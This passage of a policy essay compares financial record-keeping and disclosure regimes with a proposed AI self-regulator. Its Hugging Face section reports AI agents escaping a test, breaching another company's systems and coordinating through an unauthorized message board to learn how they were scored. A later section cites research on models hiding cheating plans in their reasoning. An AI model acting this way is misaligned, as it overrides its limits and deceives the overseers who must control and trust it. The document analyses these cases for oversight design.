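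The CAT costs far more to run than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated annual running costs of about $55.8 million, but the budget that the SROs first approved for 2025 was over $248 million. Much of the increase came from volume. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, over ten times the roughly 14.6 trillion records a year projected in the plan. The cost per record was thus less than half of the original estimate. Later cuts, some of them through SEC exemptions, brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

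Privacy has been as contentious as cost. The original plan would have put customers' social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers into the database. The SEC dropped these in 2020 and stopped requiring Americans' names, addresses and birth years in February 2025. In January 2026 it removed the remaining requirements to collect customer information and allowed the SROs to delete what they already held. Regulators can still track a customer by a code, but they have to ask the brokerage for the customer's identity. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, called for abolishing the CAT altogether, and a lawsuit in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require it.

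The dispute over funding is the part most relevant to an AI SRO. The original plan expected the SROs and their members to share the cost. A 2023 SEC order then let the SROs pass their entire share on to the brokerages (Eleventh Circuit, 2025). A brokers' trade association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and the Eleventh Circuit struck the order down on July 25, 2025. National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025) gives two of the reasons: the SROs could make others pay while keeping control of the system, and the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The ruling left the database running. The SEC approved a new funding model in March 2026, and opponents challenged it in court within about a week.

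On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. Brokerages and SROs would report nearly the same information as now, but to the SEC or its chosen contractor, and Congress would fund the database. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC still considers the database necessary but found it hard to administer through 29 owners. The change may not save the industry much, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the SROs, which will probably pass them on. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, blames the present structure for "insular decision making" and cost overruns. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

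The SEC shares the blame with the SROs, because it ordered the project, underestimated its cost and approved the funding model that the court rejected. Still, the SROs spent 12 years building a shared record, and the SEC, which supervises them, now wants to run it. Supporters of an AI SRO who expect it to operate a common database of incidents or agents' activity should settle early who controls the database, who pays for it and how much data it needs.

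### A record set for one AI model

Suppose a developer trains a model between January and June and releases it in August. The records below apply the brokers' approach to model development, and no single law requires all of them.

| Record | What the developer would keep | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data and checkpoints | Sources and filtering of training data; saved copies of the model at set stages, each with a digital fingerprint | Whether the model that passed the tests is the one on sale |
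| Evaluations | Every run, with its settings, date and full result, including failed and abandoned runs | Whether the developer published only the favorable results |
| Agents' actions | Commands, use of outside tools, messages between agents, and the permissions they had | What an agent did, and when it went beyond its task |
| Safety decisions | The decision, the evidence available, any objections, and the names of those who approved it | Who knew about a problem before release |
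| Incidents | Time of discovery, evidence, people told, and corrective steps | Whether the developer reported and fixed the problem on time |

A developer might set a limit of 50 points on a test of biological knowledge, run the test five times, and get scores of 44, 57, 61, 48 and 46. Its public summary mentions only the final 46. An auditor with a fixed set of documents would see that the model passed, while an inspector with the full log would see two scores above the limit and could ask what was different about those runs. The testers might have made a harmless scoring mistake. They might also have given the model better instructions and a search tool, in which case the higher scores would be closer to what a determined user could achieve.

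The inspector could then check the digital fingerprints in the checkpoint records. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the August model's fingerprint doesn't match that of the model that scored 46, the developer changed the model after testing it. The decision record would show who approved the release and whether they had seen the scores of 57 and 61. A named manager who had to sign would have a reason to ask for the full results first.

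AI developers could model their retention periods on those for brokers. A brokerage firm keeps the terms of a customer's account for six years after the account closes, because a dispute can begin late. A developer could keep the core records for as long as anyone uses the model and for some years afterwards. It could keep routine agent logs for less time, just as brokerage firms keep reports on unusual account activity for 18 months.

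Brokerage rules guard against employees who alter records. An AI agent with access to a developer's computers might also be able to change or delete the log of its own actions, a risk brokerages have not had to worry about. The log should therefore go to a separate system where the agent can't overwrite it.

### What AI laws require

Existing AI laws require some of these records, but mostly as summaries. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for general-purpose models and more for those that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice specifies the details.

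| Record | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Data and checkpoints | No specific duty | Describe the training method and where the data came from; no duty to save each checkpoint |
| Evaluations | Large developers publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results | Document test methods and results; signatories keep the documentation for ten years after release |
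| Agents' actions | No specific duty | No general duty to keep a full log |
| Safety decisions | Large developers publish a framework that describes their internal governance | Signatories keep track of key decisions about systemic risk |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Signatories send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

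New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 came closest to the brokers' rules. It would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for five years after the model went out of use. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, which doesn't require developers to keep such records.

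A brokerage has to keep all its business messages, including those its managers would rather not keep, whereas a developer writing a summary for California decides which tests to emphasize. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a regulator who suspects one would need the underlying results to prove it. The European documentation is fuller, and the EU's AI Office can request it, but neither system gives inspectors a continuous, tamper-evident record of a developer's work.

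### What the Hugging Face logs showed

The reviews of July's attack on Hugging Face give an idea of what such a record could do. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports in August 2026. The agents had left a trail of actions, messages and written reasoning, which let the reviewers reconstruct much of what happened. They could estimate how many agents had joined the attack, and they found that agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating through an unauthorized message board. METR also concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the agents' test was scored.

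An ordinary incident report could not have settled these points. It might have said that agents escaped a test and entered another company's systems, but regulators would still have had to guess whether one agent had malfunctioned or hundreds had cooperated. Which of these happened affects the remedy, because a developer that believes one agent misbehaved might not think to block communication among the rest.

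The logs were much less useful for detecting the attack as it happened. By OpenAI's account, it worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it. NASD had a similar problem with Stanford, because it held several warnings but had no system for combining them. To stop an attack in progress, a developer would need people or software to monitor the logs as they come in, as FINRA's computers monitor trading. The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for access, whereas a FINRA examiner can demand records from a member.

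### Limits on what records can reveal

The CAT's tenfold overrun in data volume is a warning for anyone who wants to log everything an AI agent does. A large developer may run huge numbers of agents, each of which can take thousands of steps a day, and most of this activity would never interest a regulator. Saved copies of models are easier to store. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, so a hundred copies would need about 200 terabytes, which is little for a company that can afford to train such a model. An SRO could start by requiring complete records of training, testing and release decisions, then require full agent logs only for internal agents and other high-risk uses.

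Developers will rightly object that these records contain their most valuable secrets. But brokers' records are confidential too, and inspectors read them without publishing them. A developer could keep its checkpoints on its own premises and let an inspector verify the fingerprints there. For published documents, California partly addresses the problem by letting a developer black out trade secrets but requiring it to keep the full version for five years. Records could still be stolen. A detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack would be worth stealing from the developer or the SRO, so copying every record into one central database would be a mistake.

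Users' privacy is a problem mainly for the logs of agents that serve the public, since most records of training and safety decisions needn't contain users' conversations. For those logs, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) offers a workable compromise. A developer could store activity under coded account numbers and give an inspector a name only after a specific request. This would slow some investigations, as it does in finance, and it would protect users less well than it protects traders, because a conversation can identify someone even without a name.

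The reasoning that many models write before they answer is the least reliable of these records. It can omit what influenced the answer, which limits its value as evidence of intent. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had evidently used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39 percent. Newer models may do better or worse, but an inspector can't assume that a model behaved well because its reasoning shows no misconduct. METR's finding about motive in the Hugging Face attack is therefore less certain than the record of which systems the agents entered.

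Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less informative by penalizing parts of it during training. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so. When they penalized the model in training for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out but often continued to cheat. Similarly, when bankers moved their conversations to WhatsApp, their firms' archives looked better because the damaging material was elsewhere. An AI SRO could at least require developers to record whether they had penalized a model's written reasoning in training, so that inspectors would know how much weight to give it.

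## Whether public disclosure of records changes behaviour

A FINRA examiner can demand a brokerage's emails, but the brokerage's customers cannot. FINRA publishes a much smaller set of facts about brokers and trades, on the theory that customers and employers will punish bad conduct once they can see it. Economists have tested this theory on brokers' histories and bond prices, and publication worked much better for prices.

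### How a complaint reaches BrokerCheck

Firms and regulators report a broker's history on standard forms. A firm files Form U4 to register a broker and Form U5 when the broker leaves, and regulators report their own actions on Form U6. According to FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information*, the forms go into the Central Registration Depository (CRD), a database that regulators use to plan examinations and firms use in hiring. BrokerCheck shows the public part of the database.

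If a client's written complaint about a broker claims more than $5,000, the brokerage must report it, and nobody has to check first whether it is true. An oral complaint goes into the database only if the firm settles it for more than $15,000. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) gives these thresholds and adds that a firm usually has 30 days to file. Most information then appears on BrokerCheck the next day (SEC, 2015), and the broker can add a comment to the entry.

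Under its disclosure rule, FINRA withholds part of the database from the public, including firms' internal reviews, the reason a firm gives on Form U5 for a broker's departure, and anything filed solely for regulators. BrokerCheck does show whether a firm is on FINRA's restricted list. A broker's full entry stays up for ten years after they leave the industry, and records of some serious events, such as criminal convictions, stay up longer.

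### Brokers with a record

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses the BrokerCheck histories of about 1.2 million people registered at some point between 2005 and 2015. It counts only six of BrokerCheck's 23 categories of entry as misconduct, including customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award, final regulatory penalties and criminal convictions. It excludes complaints that were pending or that the firm had denied.

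By this measure, 7.28 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. The median settlement was $40,000, more than half of a typical American household's net worth at the time.

Misconduct was concentrated in a small group. Of the currently registered advisers with a record, 27 percent had two or more entries (roughly a third, according to the paper's abstract). If misconduct were spread randomly among advisers, only about 2 percent of those with one entry would have received a second in the time available. In the first year after an entry, an adviser had an 11 percent chance of another, compared with 0.6 percent for advisers in general. Some of those second entries may concern the same events as the first, but the risk was still about 4 percent after five years.

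Employers did react to new misconduct. Almost half of the advisers involved had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, often at a firm that paid less and already employed more people with records. The share of advisers with records varied widely between firms. It was more than one in seven at Oppenheimer & Co. and about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

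It is hard to tell how much of this punishment came from publicity. A firm already knows about complaints against its own brokers and might fire them even without BrokerCheck. The public record should matter more to customers and to the next employer, but many employers still hired these advisers.

Customers may not look at the records. Egan and colleagues found more misconduct at firms that serve ordinary investors, and in counties with older and less educated residents. They suggest that some firms specialize in customers who don't know that the records exist or can't interpret them. Disclosure also can't deter brokers who don't know about it. When Honigsberg and Jacob telephoned 554 brokers to ask about the system, only 19 agreed to talk, and several of those were surprised to learn that the public could see allegations against them.

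### Deleting a record

BrokerCheck includes unproven complaints, so brokers need a way to remove false ones. In a process called expungement, an arbitrator can recommend deleting a complaint if it was false or clearly mistaken, or if the broker was not involved, and a court must then confirm the decision. FINRA describes these grounds as narrow, but arbitrators applied them generously.

Honigsberg and Jacob found 6,660 expungement requests filed from 2007 to 2016, covering about 12 percent of the allegations that customers and firms had made. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits. An earlier version of their paper, *Deleting misconduct*, gives a 70 percent success rate because it also counts requests that never got a decision. Brokers who won expungement were later 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, which suggests that arbitrators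 were not deleting only false complaints.

That comparison can't show that deletion caused the later misconduct, because brokers who attract one complaint may be more likely to attract another. Honigsberg and Jacob therefore used the fact that FINRA's software drew the list of possible arbitrators for each case at random, so some brokers got a lenient list and others a strict one. The list should affect a broker's later conduct only by changing the result of the case. Among brokers whose result depended on the list, those who won went on to have, on average, 0.31 more years with an allegation or another expungement than those who lost. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm.

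Much of the increase came from further expungements, so part of it may only reflect that people who had won an expungement learned to request another. But the effect on careers suggests that employers care whether an allegation is on the record, even when they already know about it.

The study still can't isolate the effect of *public* disclosure, because expungement deletes the entry from the regulators' database as well as from BrokerCheck. A broker who wins expungement faces lighter penalties for a second offense because FINRA no longer counts the first. An AI self-regulator should therefore keep its own copy of any entry it removes from public view, unless the entry was false.

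FINRA tightened the process on October 16, 2023. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 23-12* (2023) sets out the changes. Most of them concern "straight-in" requests, in which a broker brings a case against their own firm and the customer who complained is not a party. Firms had little reason to fight these cases. FINRA now draws three specially trained arbitrators at random, the broker can't reject any of them, and all three must agree. State regulators get notice and can attend. A broker must also file within two years of the end of the customer's case, or within three years of the first report if the complaint never became a case.

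The first row of the table comes from a report by investor advocates that Mondovisione (2023) summarizes, and it counts arbitrators' awards. The other rows come from FINRA and count individual complaints, so the comparison with the first row is approximate.

| Straight-in requests decided | Decided | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to August 2023 | 2,506 | 2,259 | 90% |
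| 2024 | 62 | 38 | 61% |
| 2025 | 254 | 174 | 69% |
| January and February 2026 | 61 | 46 | 75% |

*Expungement Requests at Finra Drop Nearly 80% Following Reforms* (Rozen, 2024) reports that brokers filed 143 stand-alone requests to expunge records in the first 13 and a half months after the reforms, compared with 681 in the same period a year earlier. A rush to file before the deadline had inflated the earlier figure, and some brokers moved their requests to courts or private arbitrators with weaker rules. New filings with FINRA then more than doubled, from 144 in 2024 to 313 in 2025. The reforms have made deletion harder, but arbitrators still grant most requests.

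Brokers also have a fair grievance, because a false allegation can hurt a career and is expensive to clear. Most of the brokers who told Honigsberg and Jacob what clearing one cost said between $25,000 and $50,000. In FINRA's latest review of its arbitration system, some commenters want a way to remove demonstrably false complaints without formal expungement, according to JD Supra's *FINRA Seeks Feedback on Modernizing Its Arbitration Forum*. Honigsberg and Jacob recommend relying more on checking complaints before publishing them, which would address the problem earlier.

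### Bond prices

Publication worked better in the market for corporate bonds. Until 2002, an investor selling a bond usually called a few dealers and took the best offer, without seeing what others had just paid. In a 1998 speech, Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained that people buying a car or a house had better information about prices. He asked NASD to make dealers report their bond trades and to publish the prices.

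Many dealers objected. A dealer who buys a large block of bonds may need days to resell it, and if other traders can see the purchase, they can guess that the dealer needs to sell and offer less. Dealers warned that they would hold fewer bonds as a result, which would make it harder for investors to trade. Under pressure from the SEC, NASD went ahead in stages, starting its Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE) on July 1, 2002.

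| Date | Bonds whose prices NASD began to publish |
|---|---|
| July 2002 | Investment-grade bonds from issues of at least $1 billion, and 50 high-yield bonds |
| March 2003 | Bonds rated A- or higher from issues of at least $100 million |
| April 2003 | 120 bonds rated BBB, the lowest investment grade |
| October 2004 to February 2005 | Nearly all other corporate bonds |

Dealers had to report their trades to NASD from the first day, including trades in bonds whose prices NASD did not yet publish. When NASD later published those prices, only the public gained information, which allowed a comparison that the expungement study could not make.

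Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007), in *Transparency and Liquidity*, used the 120 BBB bonds as an experiment. They matched the more actively traded ones with similar BBB bonds whose prices were not published. To measure trading costs, they looked for cases in which a dealer bought a bond from one customer and soon sold it to another, and compared how the dealer's margin changed in each group. A dealer who bought at $99 and resold at $101 made a margin of $2, which the two customers in effect paid. If the margin fell by 50 cents on the bonds with published prices and by 20 cents on the others, the estimated effect of publication would be a 30-cent reduction.

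Margins on bonds whose prices were published fell relative to margins on bonds whose prices stayed hidden, except on the very largest trades. This was probably because investors could reject a bad offer once they knew what others had paid. Publishing prices made no difference to trading costs for bonds that rarely traded, perhaps because the last published price was often weeks old. Trading volume did not rise.

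Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006) estimated that after the first stage, large investors' trading costs fell by about 50 percent on bonds whose prices NASD published, and by about 20 percent on bonds whose prices it did not. Something else may have lowered costs across the whole market, although the study allowed for several possible causes. Alternatively, investors may have used the published prices to value similar bonds. If so, the bonds whose prices stayed hidden in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment also benefited from TRACE, and the experiment understates its effect.

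The dealers were partly right about trading, though. Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013) studied all the stages and found the largest effects in the last, which covered mainly high-yield bonds. Prices for the same bond on the same day varied about 25 percent less, but trading activity fell by about 41 percent. Investors who could still trade got fairer prices, while others may have found no dealer willing to buy.

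NASD had anticipated part of this problem. It published the exact size of a trade only up to $5 million for investment-grade bonds and $1 million for high-yield bonds. For larger trades, the public saw only that the size exceeded the limit, while NASD saw the full amount.

### Why prices are easier to publish than conduct

The two parties to a bond trade agree on the price and each keeps a record of it, but a complaint is one person's account of what another person did, so someone has to judge it before readers can rely on it. The broker has a strong reason to contest that judgment and may spend $25,000 trying to have the complaint expunged, which dealers don't do with prices.

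Prices are also easier to use. An investor who sees that a bond sold for $101 an hour ago can refuse to pay $104. A client who finds a five-year-old settlement on BrokerCheck has to work out what happened, whether it is likely to happen again, and whether another broker would be better.

Published prices also help investors who never read them, because a dealer doesn't know which customers have checked and may offer all of them a better price. Records of conduct protect these investors less well. If informed clients avoid a broker with a bad history, the broker can move to a firm whose clients don't check.

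The AI information most like a price is a record of which model version a developer tested, when, on which standard test, and with what result, because these details are factual and comparable. A developer's statement that it takes safety seriously is closer to a broker's comment on a complaint. But even a test score is less reliable than a price, because a developer can train a model to do well on a published test, and no second party has an independent record of the result unless an outside evaluator repeats the test.

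### What AI developers publish

The best-known measure of openness among AI developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. Developers score one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as where they got their training data and how they tested for risks. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

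The rise in 2024 suggests that publicity can change developers' behaviour. The researchers asked developers to report on themselves, and many disclosed information they had never published. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because that year's edition changed the questions and added companies such as xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

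Members of the Frontier Model Forum received middling scores. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. If they are right, a ranking would improve the worst performers more than the rest.

The index counts what developers disclose but doesn't check whether it is true. The same limit applies to system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A reader can see that a card has no section on biological weapons, but not whether the developer left out unfavorable test runs.

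In 2025, AI developers published several system and model cards weeks after releasing the product. OpenAI released its research tool Deep Research on February 2 and the system card on February 25. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI published Grok 4's card about six weeks after release. OpenAI published no separate card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

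These cases attracted attention because of the delays, so they are not evidence of how often delays happen. They show how a developer can avoid a deadline that depends on words such as "release" or "frontier." Google, for example, described the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, which should leave less room for such delays.

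Broader surveys have also found gaps. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Only four had a system card specific to the agent, and 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Agents often run on models that have their own cards, but a model that is safe in conversation may be less safe with access to someone's email and bank account. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh, Chim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports by developers and found that reporting on bias and environmental effects had become less common over time.

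One advantage of a voluntary card over a compulsory form is that a developer can describe a problem nobody thought to ask about. A good rule would keep that freedom and also require every developer to publish a short list of facts on the day of release.

### Google's confidential audits

Under Google's plan for the FARO, each developer's safety framework would be public, but the yearly audit against it would stay confidential, so the public would not be able to find out whether the developer had followed its framework.

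Google wants confidentiality to prevent the misuse of security findings and to protect intellectual property. The first reason is strong, because an auditor might discover that contractors can copy a model's parameters, or that phrasing a request in a particular way defeats the model's safeguards. Publishing either flaw before the developer had fixed it would help criminals exploit it. Developers may also be franker with an auditor who won't publish what they say.

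FINRA doesn't normally publish its examination reports on individual firms either. But when it punishes a firm, it usually publishes the case, and customers can find it on BrokerCheck. Google's plan has no equivalent. If the FARO received a damning report and did nothing, its federal supervisor might find out, but customers, journalists and other developers would not. NASD knew about the Nasdaq dealers' convention for four years before two academics found the pattern in public price data. No comparable data would reveal that a developer had ignored its own safety framework.

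Google would also let developers respond to problems before the report is final. This could get flaws fixed quickly, which matters more than embarrassing the company. But Google doesn't say whether the final report would still list problems the developer had already fixed. If it didn't, a developer could make the same mistake every year, correct it each time the auditor arrived, and build up a clean record. The FARO would then lack the kind of information about repeat offenses that makes brokers' records useful for predicting misconduct.

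Google already follows a different rule when its Project Zero team finds flaws in other companies' software. The team gives the company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if the company has not finished. Since 2025 it has also announced within about a week that it has found a flaw, naming the product but not explaining how an attacker could exploit it. The same rule would suit a finding that an AI developer had skipped a test, since criminals could do little with that information. It would not suit every finding about a dangerous open-weight model, because a developer can patch its own service but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

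### Publishing part of an audit

Nguyen and colleagues propose a middle course that separates public ratings, confidential findings and classified details. They would define these categories from the first day because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

The table applies this idea to four findings that an auditor might make.

| Finding | What the public would see | What the developer and the regulator would see | What only officials with security clearance would see |
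|---|---|---|---|
| The developer skipped a required test | The name of the test and the date the developer finally ran it | The reasons and who approved the decision | Nothing further |
| Contractors could copy the model's parameters | A serious security finding and, later, whether the developer fixed it on time | Which systems were exposed | Any intelligence about attempted theft |
| The model can help design a biological weapon | A high risk rating and whether safeguards passed | Results and required safeguards, without instructions for a weapon | The dangerous answers themselves |
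| The auditor could not get some records | That the audit was incomplete | Which records were missing | Nothing further |

Finance has a rule for the second case, in which a firm deserves time to fix a problem but should not be able to hide it forever. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The board publishes part of each inspection report at once, but keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. In 2011 it published criticisms of Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, that it had made in 2008. Google lists the PCAOB among its precedents for the FARO, so it could adopt this rule and keep its own model.

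The rule gives a firm a reason to act, and anyone who later reads the criticism knows the firm had a fair chance to avoid it. But firms never have to reveal the problems they fix. An AI self-regulator could publish the number of serious findings at each developer and how many days they took to fix, while keeping the details private. It should also keep every finding in its own files so that examiners can recognize recurring problems.

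Someone would still have to stop developers from labeling embarrassing findings as security secrets. The federal supervisor could read a random sample of the withheld findings each year and order the release of any that failed the published test for secrecy. FINRA can keep firms anonymous by publishing what it finds across thousands of examinations. There are only about a dozen AI developers, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous finding concerned. It would be simpler to name the company and withhold the dangerous details.

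## What happens without a strong public supervisor

SAFA, the three AI developers' planned standards body, would start without the public oversight that Steele considers essential. Banks and investment firms have also run important parts of their industry with weak or no public backing. Some of these arrangements failed badly, but others lasted for decades.

### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a set of interest rates published in London every working day. Lenders around the world used these rates to set interest on mortgages and company loans. A company might agree to pay LIBOR plus 2 percentage points, for example, so its interest bill rose and fell with LIBOR. Traders also used LIBOR in derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate. By 2012 at least $300 trillion of contracts depended on LIBOR, according to HM Treasury's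 *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012).

A trade association, the British Bankers' Association (BBA), ran LIBOR. Each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. The data company Thomson Reuters collected the answers, discarded the highest and lowest, and averaged the rest. It produced 150 rates a day, covering ten currencies and 15 loan lengths from overnight to a year. A bank could give an answer without having borrowed anything, and many of these loans had hardly any market, so the answer was often an estimate.

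Discarding the extreme answers made it harder, but not impossible, for one bank to move the rate. In the example below, eight banks submit answers, and the calculation drops the two highest and two lowest.

| | Answers submitted (%) | Answers averaged (%) | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight banks are honest | 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 3.04, 3.05, 3.06, 3.07 | 3.02, 3.03, 3.04, 3.05 | 3.035 |
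| One bank submits 3.00 instead of 3.05 | 3.00, 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 3.04, 3.06, 3.07 | 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 3.04 | 3.025 |
| Another also submits 3.00 instead of 3.04 | 3.00, 3.00, 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 3.06, 3.07 | 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 | 3.015 |

In the second row, the calculation drops the false answer, but the rate still falls by a hundredth of a percentage point because the average now includes an honest answer of 3.01. On $10 billion of contracts that pay three months' interest, one side gains $250,000 from that drop and the other loses the same amount.

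Banks had two reasons to lie. Their traders could profit from a small change in the rate. During the financial crisis, managers also worried about their bank's reputation, because the BBA published every bank's answers each day and a high answer suggested that other banks considered that bank risky. Barclays lied for both reasons. Its traders asked the staff who submitted its rates for figures that suited their trades, and managers later told those staff to submit lower figures to avoid bad publicity. Employees told the compliance department about problems with the submissions three times, and each time it failed to deal with them. Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009.

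The BBA was badly placed to stop this. The banks on the panels also used LIBOR and had a large role in overseeing it through a committee whose membership was secret. The committee did not publish any action it took over suspicious answers. The public regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had no direct power over LIBOR because the law did not treat submitting rates or running the benchmark as regulated activities. The minister Greg Clark concluded in a UK government announcement that "the self-regulation of LIBOR has failed."

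Public authorities had warnings about LIBOR. Journalists questioned the rates in the spring of 2008, and that June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent the Bank of England suggestions for reform. The British Bankers' Association reviewed LIBOR itself the same year and kept control of it.

The penalties came later. In June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million, reduced from £85 million because the bank settled early, and American authorities fined it $360 million. UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion that December, and Deutsche Bank $2.5 billion in 2015. Prosecutors had less success against individuals. A London jury convicted the trader Tom Hayes in 2015, but the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction ten years later because the judge had misdirected the jury.

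Martin Wheatley, the FSA official who led the 2012 review, wanted the law to cover submitting rates and running LIBOR. He recommended replacing the BBA as administrator and requiring banks to support their submissions with real transactions, keep records of those transactions and undergo regular outside audits. The UK government accepted all his recommendations, and a subsidiary of the exchange company Intercontinental Exchange took over LIBOR in 2014. But banks were making too few of the loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure, and supervision could not fix that. Regulators eventually pushed markets toward rates calculated from actual transactions, and the main dollar LIBOR rates ended in June 2023.

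Wheatley recommended delaying publication of each bank's answers by three months, because publishing them immediately gave banks a reason to lie. A public ranking of AI developers based on self-reported test scores could also give developers a reason to lie.

Wheatley also saw no noticeable fall in the use of LIBOR after the scandal. This counts against a prediction in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026). Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, wants Congress to create an SRO for AI. He predicts that no one would use an AI product developed outside its standards, just as no investor would use a broker outside FINRA. But the law requires brokers to join FINRA, so it is hard to tell whether investors would avoid non-members if they had the choice. LIBOR's users could have chosen another benchmark, but most stayed because so many existing contracts relied on LIBOR. Customers who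 had built their business around an AI model might be just as slow to leave.

### The SEC's program for investment banks

Unlike the LIBOR panels, America's large investment banks had a public supervisor, but they could leave its program whenever they liked. The SEC regulated their brokerages, though not the parent companies or the parents' other subsidiaries. In 2004 it created the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entity program to cover each group as a whole. It directly supervised five groups under the program: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They agreed to:

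- let the SEC inspect the parent company's books and records
- report regularly on the finances of the whole group
- maintain and document a system for controlling risk
- hold capital equal to at least 10 percent of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more
- keep enough cash and similar assets to survive a year without unsecured loans

In return, their brokerages could use mathematical models to calculate how much capital they needed, which was more favorable to them than the SEC's standard method. The European Union also planned to restrict foreign groups that had no group-wide supervisor at home. The banks therefore had good reasons to join, even though no American law required them to.

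In March 2008 lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns, and within a week it agreed to be sold to JPMorgan with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that the bank collapsed even though it had met the SEC program's capital and liquidity requirements. The liquidity requirement prepared banks for losing their unsecured loans, but Bear Stearns could no longer borrow even against good collateral.

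SEC staff had seen many of the warning signs. They knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage investments than its internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers were short of staff and perhaps too close to the traders they were supposed to check. Yet the staff did not make the bank reduce its mortgage investments or its borrowing. The SEC had also approved four of the five banks before its inspectors had finished examining them, and it let the banks' internal auditors do work that its own rule assigned to outside auditors. About 13 people monitored the banks, and another seven inspected them.

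The inspector general did not claim that these failures caused the collapse. By the time the report came out on September 25, 2008, the program had little left to supervise. Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were coming under Federal Reserve supervision. SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the program the day after the report came out. He said recent months had made clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He also said the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's authority.

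Cox had an interest in blaming the program's design instead of his own agency. The SEC could have finished its inspections before approving the banks, whether or not the program was voluntary. But he may be right that staff hesitated to demand painful changes from banks that could leave the program. Like the banks, an AI developer could meet every requirement of a safety framework designed for the wrong kind of failure.

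### Britain's self-regulators

Britain's system in the late 1980s looked more like the American one. Under the Financial Services Act 1986, investment firms needed authorization, and most got it by joining one of five self-regulatory organizations (SROs). The Securities and Investments Board (SIB), a private company funded by the industry, supervised the SROs using powers the government had delegated to it. The SIB could withdraw its recognition of an SRO, but that was too drastic for ordinary failures because it would have left the SRO's members without a regulator. The SIB had much less power to deal with those members directly.

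The weakness mattered when firms began selling personal pensions. From 1988, employees could leave their employer's pension scheme and buy a personal pension instead. Salespeople, who often earned commission, persuaded hundreds of thousands of them to do so, many against their own interests. An employee who earned £15,000, and whose employer paid another 8 percent of that into the scheme, would give up £1,200 a year and often a guaranteed pension by leaving, and would then pay the new provider's charges.

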